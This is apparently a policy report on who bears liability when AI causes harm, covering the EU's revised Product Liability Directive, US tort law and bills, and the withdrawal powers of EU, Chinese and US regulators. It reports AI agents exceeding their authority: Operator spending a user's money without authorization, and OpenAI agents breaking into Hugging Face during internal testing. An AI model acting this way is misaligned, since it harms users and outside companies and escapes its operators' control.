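The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces rules from 1985. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A copy of the assistant that the hospital bought before then stays under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies it after that date.

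Liability under the directive is strict. The patient must prove the injury, the defect and the link between them, but not that anybody was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software counts as a product whether customers download it or use it over the internet, and the directive's preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

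Information is not a product, which could matter for software that gives advice. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The software firm could argue that a wrong dose is also bad information. But it sold a tool for working out doses, and if courts accepted this argument for every tool that answers in words, much AI software would fall outside the directive.

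Several firms can be liable for the same injury.

| Firm | Liable under the directive? | Its likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Software firm | Yes, as manufacturer of the assistant | The assistant was as safe as anyone could expect |
| Model developer | Yes, if the model was a defective component that made the assistant defective | The fault lay in the assistant's design |
| Cloud company | Perhaps, if its hosting is a service the assistant cannot work without | It ran the model without changing it |
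| Hospital | No, unless it built or substantially modified the assistant | It only used the product |

The patient can still sue the hospital for medical negligence under national law.

A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes a manufacturer itself. If the software firm downloaded the model and retrained it on old ward notes, it would probably be liable for harm caused by the outdated rule the model learned. If it retrained the model through the developer's fine-tuning service, the developer could remain liable too, because a manufacturer keeps control over changes it authorizes.

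The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A volunteer group that published the model would therefore owe the patient nothing, and the software firm would be liable for the model's faults as well as its own. A company that releases an open-weight model to win customers for its other services has a weaker claim to the exemption.

EU countries must turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026 (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). If a country misses the deadline, the patient generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private firm and would have to rely on existing national law, which judges must read in line with the directive as far as they can. Countries also decide how firms share the cost afterwards, and within limits they may remove the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect when the product went on sale.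 A developer would want that defence for a fault that no known test could have found.

### The patient's claim, step by step

Suppose the hospital bought the assistant in January 2027 and the overdose caused $10 million of harm. The medical record and the saved conversation make the patient's claim plausible, so the court can order the defendants to disclose relevant evidence, such as the hidden instructions, test results and history of model versions. The court has to protect trade secrets, but a firm can't withhold everything by calling it a trade secret. Because the duty to disclose falls on defendants, the patient has a reason to sue every firm that might have evidence of what caused the overdose.

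The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose what the court ordered, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Advising someone to take a whole day's medicine at once might well count as an obvious malfunction.

Another presumption applies when the technology is too complex for the patient to prove the case even after disclosure. The patient then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. A defendant can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

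In the overdose tests, correcting either the model or the dose check would have prevented all the harm, so each firm can blame the other. The developer has a defence if the defect is attributable to the design of the product that contains its component. This defence is good against a complaint about the missing dose check, but weaker against evidence that the model gets doses wrong.

If both firms are liable, the directive applies joint and several liability, so the patient may claim the whole $10 million from either one. The hospital's failure to have a pharmacist check the dose doesn't reduce that sum. The firm that pays can then seek a contribution from the other, which is called recourse. Joint and several liability solves the 200 percent problem for the patient, who doesn't have to wait for the firms to settle their shares. The firms still have to divide the bill under national law,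 and the judge can't determine from the tests whether to divide it 50–50 or 90–10.

### What the directive leaves out

Only individuals can claim under the directive, for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data. The hospital can't recover its own losses this way, and neither can someone who loses only money. ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) mentions a report that OpenAI's agent Operator spent a user's money without authorization. A European user in that position would have to claim under contract law or another national rule.

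A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over careless use of AI. It would have let judges order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume that a firm's fault had caused the system's output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

The 2026 break-ins by AI agents revived the subject. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute names Brando Benifei, Axel Voss and Kim van Sparrentak among the members of the European Parliament who see gaps in the law. Uuk argues that the law doesn't fully protect the public or European businesses when large companies run harmful experiments. The revised directive does little about this, because a firm is not liable for a product it never put on the market or into service. OpenAI was testing its agents internally when they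 broke into Hugging Face, and the victim was a company.

The AI Act may be enough to prevent some incidents, but its fines don't compensate anybody for harm. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, maintains that the Act is enough to address the risks of autonomous agents.

### Negligence, defects and component parts in the United States

An American patient could sue for negligence or for a product defect. State courts have held sellers strictly liable for defective products since the 1960s. In practice, liability is strictest for manufacturing defects, where one item differs from its intended design. A model that confuses doses in every copy has a design problem instead. For design defects, many states require the victim to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm, which is close to asking whether the designer was careless.

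The rule on component parts matters most to model developers. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the common law that many courts follow, a component supplier is liable if the component is itself defective and causes the harm, or if the supplier substantially participated in building it into a product and that integration made the product defective. For example, a company that sells sound steel isn't liable for a badly designed ladder if it had no substantial part in building the steel into the ladder.

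A developer would argue that its general-purpose model is like the steel, and that the software firm turned it into a dangerous medical product. That argument is much weaker if the model often confuses doses in ordinary use, or if the developer's engineers helped design the assistant. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid helping customers with design, even when their help would make the product safer. For example, engineers who advise a customer on dose limits may make their employer liable.

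### Three rulings and their limits

The best-known American test case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbots after her 14-year-old son, a heavy user, killed himself. She also sued Google, alleging that its technology and staff had contributed to the product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas in its conversations. The judge also let the claims against Google proceed, finding that Garcia had sufficiently alleged that Google was a component-part manufacturer.

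That ruling shows that an upstream supplier can fail to get a case dismissed early, but the judge had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the app was defective or what Google had done. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes treating AI as a product as a turning point, but lists causation, changing designs and responsibility among several parties as remaining difficulties.

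In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay a passenger about C$800, including interest and fees, because its website's chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it rested on negligent misrepresentation rather than product liability. No supplier of the chatbot was a party, so the tribunal didn't have to divide the loss.

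In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own expression and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves. The software firm might try the same defence by arguing that the nurse could have checked the dose. But Google both developed the AI and offered it to the public, so the case offers little guidance on dividing liability between a developer and a deployer. The case also concerned false statements, not physical injury. Schneier thinks the ruling may not last.

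### What Congress might change

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". The article also reports that lawyers have doubts, because the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an agent acts on its own, and because it is unclear whether the model's developer or the business using it should pay.

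The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, has the most detailed answer. It would make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, and unreasonably dangerous defects, the last even if they had taken every possible care. Courts could infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause. The bill also covers financial injury, so it could apply to the Operator purchase, which the EU directive doesn't cover.

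A deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the product or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, the court would have to dismiss the deployer from the federal case on request, provided the developer was a party and could pay. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's jurisdiction, the deployer would be liable in its place and could then try to recover the money. The hospital would probably be dismissed from the federal case, since it used the assistant as intended. It could still face a malpractice suit, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

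The software firm fits both of the bill's definitions because it designed one product and operates another firm's model for customers. If the developer's terms prohibited medical dosing, building the assistant might count as a substantial modification. The developer would then not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by that modification, but it might still be strictly liable for harm that its model's dose confusion helped to cause. When both firms are at fault, the bill makes each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" that its conduct caused. That wording is odd because joint and several liability normally means liability for the whole harm, and in the overdose case each firm's conduct caused the whole harm.

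Hawley's second bill, a joint effort with Senator Chris Murphy called the AI Agent Accountability Act, concerns hacking by AI agents. According to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, operators would face civil and criminal liability if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Developers would face the same liability if they knew or should have known that the agent could hack and failed to install reasonable safeguards. A press release carried by Targeted News Service announced the bill on October 1, 2026, and Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes it as already introduced. The bill would not help the overdosed patient, whose case involved no hacking.

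Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act goes further by holding developers liable for harm by their agents even if they took reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) explains that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue. The Trump America AI Act would instead impose a duty of care on both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

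Other proposals would protect developers. The RISE Act, whose text appears on congress.wiki, would make a developer immune when a "learned professional" uses its AI to serve a client, if the developer had published the product's known limitations and kept that information up to date. The immunity would not cover recklessness. In the hospital case, it would shift the loss towards the nurses, doctors and their employer, who see the patient but can't repair the model. The Fulcrum describes a "light-touch" federal framework from 2026 under which developers would not be responsible for other people's misuse of their tools. That is hard to reconcile with Bessent's statement unless "misuse" has a narrow meaning.

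The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, has written a bill for state legislatures, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026). It would treat the developer of a very large general-purpose model as its manufacturer unless someone else altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Firms could be jointly and severally liable, with each firm's share based on its actual contribution.

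| Proposal | Main effect | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers pay for careless design and dangerous defects | Introduced, September 2025 |
| RISE Act | Open developers escape claims when professionals use their AI | Introduced in the Senate |
| Trump America AI Act | Developers and deployers owe a duty of care | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute bill | Existing state product law covers the largest models | Model text, July 2026 |
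| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers answer for agents that hack | Announced, October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Developers pay even if they were careful | Discussion draft, October 2026 |

None of these is law. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any federal bill that hasn't passed by then will lapse. In September, Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would combine a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

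### Should careful developers pay?

Most of these bills take a side on whether a developer that took reasonable care should still pay for harm. Ramakrishnan argues for a negligence rule, under which it would not have to. His main reason is that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm from AI, even though AI also produces large benefits that they can't charge for.

Suppose a developer could earn $5 million a year by supplying its model for dose advice, but the expected harm is $8 million even with every reasonable precaution. Patients and hospitals gain a further $20 million that they don't pay for. Under strict liability the developer expects to lose $3 million and refuses, although supplying the model would have left society $17 million better off. Under negligence it supplies the model. If the unpaid benefit is only $1 million, the developer still supplies the model under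 negligence and leaves society $2 million worse off, which strict liability would have prevented. The choice of rule therefore depends partly on the size of the unpaid benefits, which a court can't easily measure.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues for strict liability. In a negligence case, the victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. For a new kind of failure there may be no known precaution, so the victim would lose and the developer would have less reason to invent one. Stanciuc reports that Weil told Bloomberg current law might hold nobody liable when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Paul Ohm of Georgetown University has asked Congress for a narrower rule, which would hold both deployers and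 developers strictly liable for serious injuries and deaths from AI-related cyber incidents.

Weil also wants punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, when a small accident shows that the developer risked a catastrophe too large for any developer to pay for. Suppose the same recklessness causes 100 minor accidents for every catastrophe costing $200 billion. Adding $2 billion to the damages for each minor accident would make the developer face the full expected cost of the catastrophe, and a firm with $5 billion could pay that amount at least once. American courts would probably not allow this without new law, because the Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should rarely exceed ten times the actual loss, and $2 billion for a $1 million accident is 2,000 times the loss.

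The other point of disagreement is evidence. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of tort liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. Under negligence, an internal memo about dose confusion may prove that the developer knew and did nothing. Strict liability makes the memo less damaging, because the patient doesn't need to prove fault, but the memo would still help prove the defect. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability can't replace advance regulation, in which public bodies or neutral experts check that developers are looking for risks.

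He would also bring negligence closer to strict liability in clear cases. If a model is plainly less safe than people may legitimately expect, or does something close to a crime, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The EU's presumption for obvious malfunctions is similar. Anat Lior of Drexel University similarly told Axios that when a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the car's data.

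With that change, the choice of rule might hardly affect the overdose case, since a dose four times too high is an obvious error. It would matter much more for a harmful strategy that no test had revealed in any earlier model. However, Ryan Calo of the University of Washington expects that under current law, courts won't impose strict liability on AI makers if they regard AI as socially useful.

### Who pays after the judgment

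The firm that a court orders to pay may not bear the cost. Contracts between businesses often include an indemnity, in which one firm promises to cover the other's losses, or a cap on how much one firm can claim from the other. Software suppliers commonly set the cap at about a year's fees.

Suppose the patient collects $10 million from the software firm, and a court then assigns 60 percent of the responsibility to the developer. How much the firm and the developer each end up paying depends on the contract between them.

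| Contract term | Developer pays | Software firm pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6 million | $4 million |
| Developer's liability capped at $200,000 | $200,000 | $9.8 million |
| Software firm indemnifies the developer | Nothing | $10 million |
| Developer indemnifies the software firm | $10 million | Nothing |

Suppose the developer could spend $30,000 a year on a fix that lowers the yearly chance of such an overdose by one percentage point, preventing $100,000 of expected harm. With no special term, the fix would save the developer $60,000, so the developer would make it. With the cap, it would save the developer only $2,000, so the developer wouldn't make it. The software firm would gain the other $98,000 and would pay for the fix if it knew about it and could negotiate. Tsoy's result that moving liability changes only the fee depends on that kind of bargain, which a small customer on standard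 terms can't make.

These terms don't bind the patient. The EU directive forbids manufacturers to limit their liability to an injured person by contract, so the patient could sue the developer for the full amount. The developer would then use its indemnity against the software firm, but if that firm had only $2 million, the developer would still lose $8 million, so it has a reason to check whether its customers are insured. The directive does protect a manufacturer's agreement not to seek recourse against a small software company that supplied a component. A large developer can't use that provision, and national law determines whether it can rely on an ordinary cap.

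The Future of Life Institute complains that developers routinely use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that can't test or repair the model, and its bill would void such clauses. The AI LEAD Act would only forbid developers to limit their liability "unreasonably" in contracts with deployers. This softer wording has an advantage because it could still allow an indemnity that makes the software firm pay for harm if it insists on switching off a safeguard the developer recommends. A ban on all such clauses would weaken the firm's incentive to keep the safeguard on.

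Indemnities can also encourage care. Microsoft promises to defend business customers against copyright claims over what its AI products generate, but only if they have left the built-in filters on. A developer could make a similar promise about injuries if the customer keeps a dose limit in place. The customer would then have a financial reason to keep the limit, and the developer would have a reason to make sure it works.

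Insurance spreads the cost further, but it is harder to provide when many customers use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of a $10 million claim. The expected cost is $100 million a year. If the accidents are independent, the insurer will see more than 20 claims in fewer than one year in 500. If they all come from a common defect, with a 1 percent yearly chance of affecting every hospital at once, the expected cost is the same, but the insurer has to be ready to pay $10 billion. It will charge far more for that, limit the cover or refuse. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general business policies. A hospital with such a clause in its policy might learn only after the overdose that it isn't covered.

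### What a judgment leaves running

Paying damages doesn't oblige the software firm to stop selling the assistant, and the EU directive provides only for compensation. The AI LEAD Act would also let victims and attorneys general ask a court for an injunction. If they persuaded the judge, the injunction could restrict the assistant or take it off the market.

Firms sometimes restrict their products without a court order. In late 2025, while the Garcia case was pending, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It withdrew only that use and kept the product available. Regulators were also pressing the company, so the change can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

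Liability can also make a firm slower to withdraw a dangerous product. Under the EU directive, a court deciding whether a product was defective considers any recall, including one the firm started itself. The software firm's lawyers may therefore advise against a recall because it would help the patient's case. American federal courts generally refuse to treat a later repair as proof of a defect, so that firms won't hesitate to make one. A regulator with the power to order a recall doesn't need to wait for the firm to act or for the patient's case to reach judgment.

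## Which AI rules can take a model or product off the market?

AI laws in the EU and China let regulators order a product off the market without waiting for a lawsuit. The United States has no AI statute that does this, although its government has used export controls to pull two models and has asked another developer to hold one back. Several bills in Congress would create an explicit power to block a model. These regimes differ in which firms they can stop, and therefore in which firms they push to invest in safety.

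### How the EU can remove a product

Under Article 79 of the AI Act, a country's market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale there, can act against an AI system that threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. Suppose the hospital's software firm also sells a tool that ranks job applicants, and the authority has good reason to think it discriminates. The authority checks the tool against the Act's requirements and, if it fails, gives the firm no more than 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall it. Except in urgent cases, the firm has at least 10 working days to respond before the authority decides. The firm can also challenge the order in a national court.

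A firm that ignores the order faces a ban in that country, and the authority notifies the European Commission and the other EU countries. If nobody objects within three months, the ban counts as justified and the other countries have to take similar action. If somebody objects, the Commission decides. One national authority can therefore start a process that removes a product from all 27 countries.

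Under Article 82, if a high-risk system endangers people even though it meets every requirement, the authority can order the firm to remove the danger.

Authorities would probably handle the medication assistant differently. If it counts as a medical device, they would use the withdrawal and recall procedures in EU device law, which replace those in Article 79 where they protect people equally well.

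Deployers must themselves suspend use of a high-risk system that breaks the rules or poses a risk, according to *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026). A hospital that saw the hiring tool reject every applicant over 50 would have to stop using it without waiting for the authority to act.

### How the EU can remove a model

The Commission is responsible for general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it can ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission's AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of one of the most capable models offers commitments during this dialogue, the Commission can make them binding.

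The Commission can demand that a developer reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. For a withdrawal or recall, Article 93 requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate, which is its general test for all measures. This gives the Commission a lot of discretion over its harshest measure, though the developer has a right to respond and can go to the EU courts.

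The Act calls these measures requests, but refusing one can cost a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

The Act's definition of systemic risk covers serious effects on public health that can spread at scale along the supply chain. A dose confusion that spread through thousands of medical products might therefore qualify, though one wrong dose in one hospital does not. The software firm can also complain to the AI Office if it thinks the developer has broken the Act, but it may hesitate because a successful complaint could remove the model its product needs.

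### When the duties move to another firm

Under Article 25, a deployer can become a provider, for instance by giving a system a high-risk purpose. Suppose the hospital buys a general tool for summarizing notes and has staff use it to choose doses. If that use makes the tool high-risk, the hospital becomes the provider and would receive any order to fix or withdraw the tool.

The original supplier then stops being the provider of that system. It still has to give the hospital information and reasonable technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. A supplier can therefore avoid even this duty just by adding a sentence to its terms, which does not help the patient if the hospital ignores it.

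Modifying a model can also shift duties, but under a different test. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, explains that a firm becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification as an indication of such a change if it used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

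Few firms that fine-tune a model will come close to the threshold. Suppose the developer used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model with 100 billion parameters, so the threshold is 10²⁵. Fine-tuning takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, in the training text. If the software firm fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of old ward notes, it uses about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly 1/170,000 of the threshold. That amount of fine-tuning could easily be enough to teach the model an outdated dosing rule.

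The software firm remains the provider of the assistant, so the rules for products still apply to it. It's unclear who is responsible for the altered model. Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that the original developer is, unless the modifier sells the model under its own name. But the Act doesn't require the modifier to tell the developer what it changed, so Orrick advises developers to write reporting duties, audit rights and indemnities into their contracts.

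Developers of open-weight models are less able to do this, because such terms could disqualify them from the Act's exemptions for open-source models, though the Commission accepts proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses. Orrick also points out that the guidelines leave open whether several small modifications are counted together, so a firm that retrains a model every month should keep a running total of its modifications.

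### Which EU powers are in force

The table shows how the EU's 2026 amendments to the Act, known as the digital omnibus, changed its timetable.

| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement powers over those developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Same duties for models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
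| High-risk uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

National authorities can already open a case under Article 79, but the high-risk requirements don't apply to the hiring tool until December 2027, so authorities can't fault it for missing them before then. Private firms that put a high-risk system on the market before that date generally don't have to meet the requirements until they significantly change its design. This gives them a reason to release early and avoid significant design changes, even ones that would make the system safer.

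No authority appears to have published an order withdrawing a model or system under either article by early December 2026, when the Commission had held its powers for only four months. Europe's best-known removals of AI products came under privacy law. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks. The same authority ordered a block on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025. Privacy regulators could act quickly because they already had their powers, but they were enforcing rules about personal data, which an AI system can follow while still giving dangerous advice.

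### China's two tiers

China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services that companies offer to the public. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must complete a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). A company whose product calls a model that another firm has filed can use a lighter procedure called registration, which local CAC offices handle. The company must display the name and filing number of the model it uses. The CAC counted 302 filed services and 105 registered products at the end of 2024.

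Officials examine the model before they accept a filing, so critics call the process licensing. A technical document from 2024 lists 31 risks for applicants to test, mostly about content, from subversion to discrimination and privacy. It also covers inaccurate answers in sensitive services such as medical information. The applicant needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable.

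Regulators can revoke a filing that a company obtained with false documents. They can also suspend a service if the company commits a serious violation or refuses to correct a lesser one. The company can then ask for an administrative review or sue. In 2025 the CAC reported that the first phase of a campaign had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and mini-programs. The campaign's targets included products that had skipped filing or registration.

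The published national rules don't appear to specify what happens to a registered product if its model loses its filing. Registration depends on the product using a filed model, so the product would lose the basis for its registration. The 2024 technical document also directed companies that build on another firm's model to choose a filed one. The product's maker would probably have to stop, switch to another filed model and update its registration. By contrast, a model can keep its filing when one registered product that uses it breaks the rules.

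The hospital's assistant might fall outside both tiers, because only staff use it and the 2023 rules exclude organizations that use generative AI without offering it to the public. A chatbot that gave patients the same advice would have to go through one of the two procedures.

### The American framework that nobody can read

The voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 applies only to "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency designates using a classified test of their ability to carry out or assist cyberattacks. A model wouldn't qualify for confusing doses. The government can have access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. Those partners get the model before everyone else, so the public may wait longer than 30 days.

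*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the White House finalized the framework on August 1 but didn't publish it. Allen's organization, Protect Democracy, sued in September to obtain the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models, including advanced Chinese ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of further gaps if major developers decline to take part or the criteria are too narrow.

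The administration denies that this is licensing. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to advance innovation and strengthen cybersecurity. According to Just Security, the clause that rules out reading the framework as a mandate first appeared in the final version.

Adam Conner disagrees in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved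 a broad launch. Conner argues that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and could hardly treat the request as optional.

He is right about the pressure, but it is unclear what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. Because the framework is unpublished, a developer may not know whether it needs permission or what it must do to keep it, as a licensed firm would. The order itself gives companies no right they could enforce in court. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticizes the order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking.

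Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. His main concern is that officials could use secret criteria to reward friends, for instance by giving only one political party early access to a new model. His later article, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), extends the same argument, so the two pieces are not independent support for the licensing label.

Some members of Congress also object to the secrecy. The Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner (2026) announced in August that he and four other Democratic senators had questioned the administration's "opaque standards". The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026) calls for a public framework set in statute, so that companies and their customers can understand the rules.

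### The power to block a model

In September 2026 Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a federal AI statute. According to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026), their draft would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. States would lose the power to enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as AI that helps someone design a biological weapon.

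Rozen (2026) adds in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. What would count as reasonable was still unclear. President Trump said the same day that existing authorities were adequate, which suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules.

The talks had stalled by the end of the month. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Cruz saying that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the November election and the new Congress in January.

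*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that have since attracted more attention. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Unlike the Senate draft, none would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which is licensing in the ordinary sense. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, require models to meet federal safety standards, and hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Only the SAFE AI Act has formal sponsors from both parties, who announced it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The commerce secretary's power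 to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately, but most of the act's other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act includes no binding federal safety standards, but its July version has the most detailed procedure for stopping a model. Her office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes each step.

Very large developers would have to hire a licensed outside organization to assess their risk controls. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary. The secretary could then issue a provisional order suspending or restricting the model for up to 45 days, usually after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. A final order would require a written finding and last up to 90 days, and renewing it would require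 a new finding.

Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a fast hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violations would be crimes. No other federal official could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, which would prevent the kind of improvised action that Conner criticizes.

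The threshold is very high. A catastrophic risk means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon, committed something like a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The overdose meets neither condition, because it hurt one patient and the assistant only gave bad advice. The July version leaves states free to regulate deployers and how they use AI, so states would still handle cases like the hospital's.

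### Earlier plans for licences

Licensing AI developers had prominent supporters in 2023. In May of that year OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to the Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke those licences. By May 2025 he was telling senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

Microsoft published a more elaborate plan in May 2023, with separate rules for three layers. At the application layer, existing regulators would apply existing law, so a health authority would deal with the hospital's assistant. At the model layer, developers of the most capable models would need a licence from a new agency. At the data-centre layer, the operators that run those models would also need a licence and would have to know who their customers were. Microsoft had a commercial reason to favour the plan, since it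 sells all three layers and could afford the compliance costs more easily than a small rival. Still, the plan was unusual because the cloud company would hold its own authorization and could lose it.

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for an independent licensing body. The body would have licensed developers of sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would have needed programmes for risk management, testing before release and incident reporting. The framework was about a page long and included no procedure for revocation or appeal.

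The two senators introduced a bill in September 2025 that would bar developers from deploying advanced models unless they took part in an Energy Department testing programme. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was urging Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish risk plans before release. He didn't endorse the bill, but Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* treats his remarks as a sign of an emerging consensus that testing and transparency should be compulsory. A disclosure rule alone would be much weaker than the bill, since developers could release a model that tested badly as long as they published the results.

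### Who can lose what

The last three rows are proposals.

| Regime | Who can lose what | Trigger | Hearing or appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 79 | Integrator: the right to sell a system | A risky system breaks the Act's rules | Usually 10 working days to respond; national courts |
| EU, Article 93 | Developer: the right to supply a model | Commission considers it necessary and appropriate | Right to respond; EU courts |
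| China, filing | Provider of a public AI service: its filing or the service | False documents, a serious violation or refusal to correct one | Administrative review or lawsuit |
| China, registration | Maker of a product on a filed model: the right to offer it | A violation, and probably the loss of the model's filing | Administrative review or lawsuit |
| US, Executive Order 14409 | Developer: release on its own schedule | Unpublished | None in the order |
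| US, Senate draft | Developer: the right to release a model | Government considers it unsafe | Federal court |
| US, FRONTIER Act, July version | Developer: use of a model, for up to 90 days at a time | Written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Fast hearing; federal courts |
| US, Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Developer: its licence | Failure to meet licence conditions | Not specified |

### Which layer has the strongest reason to invest

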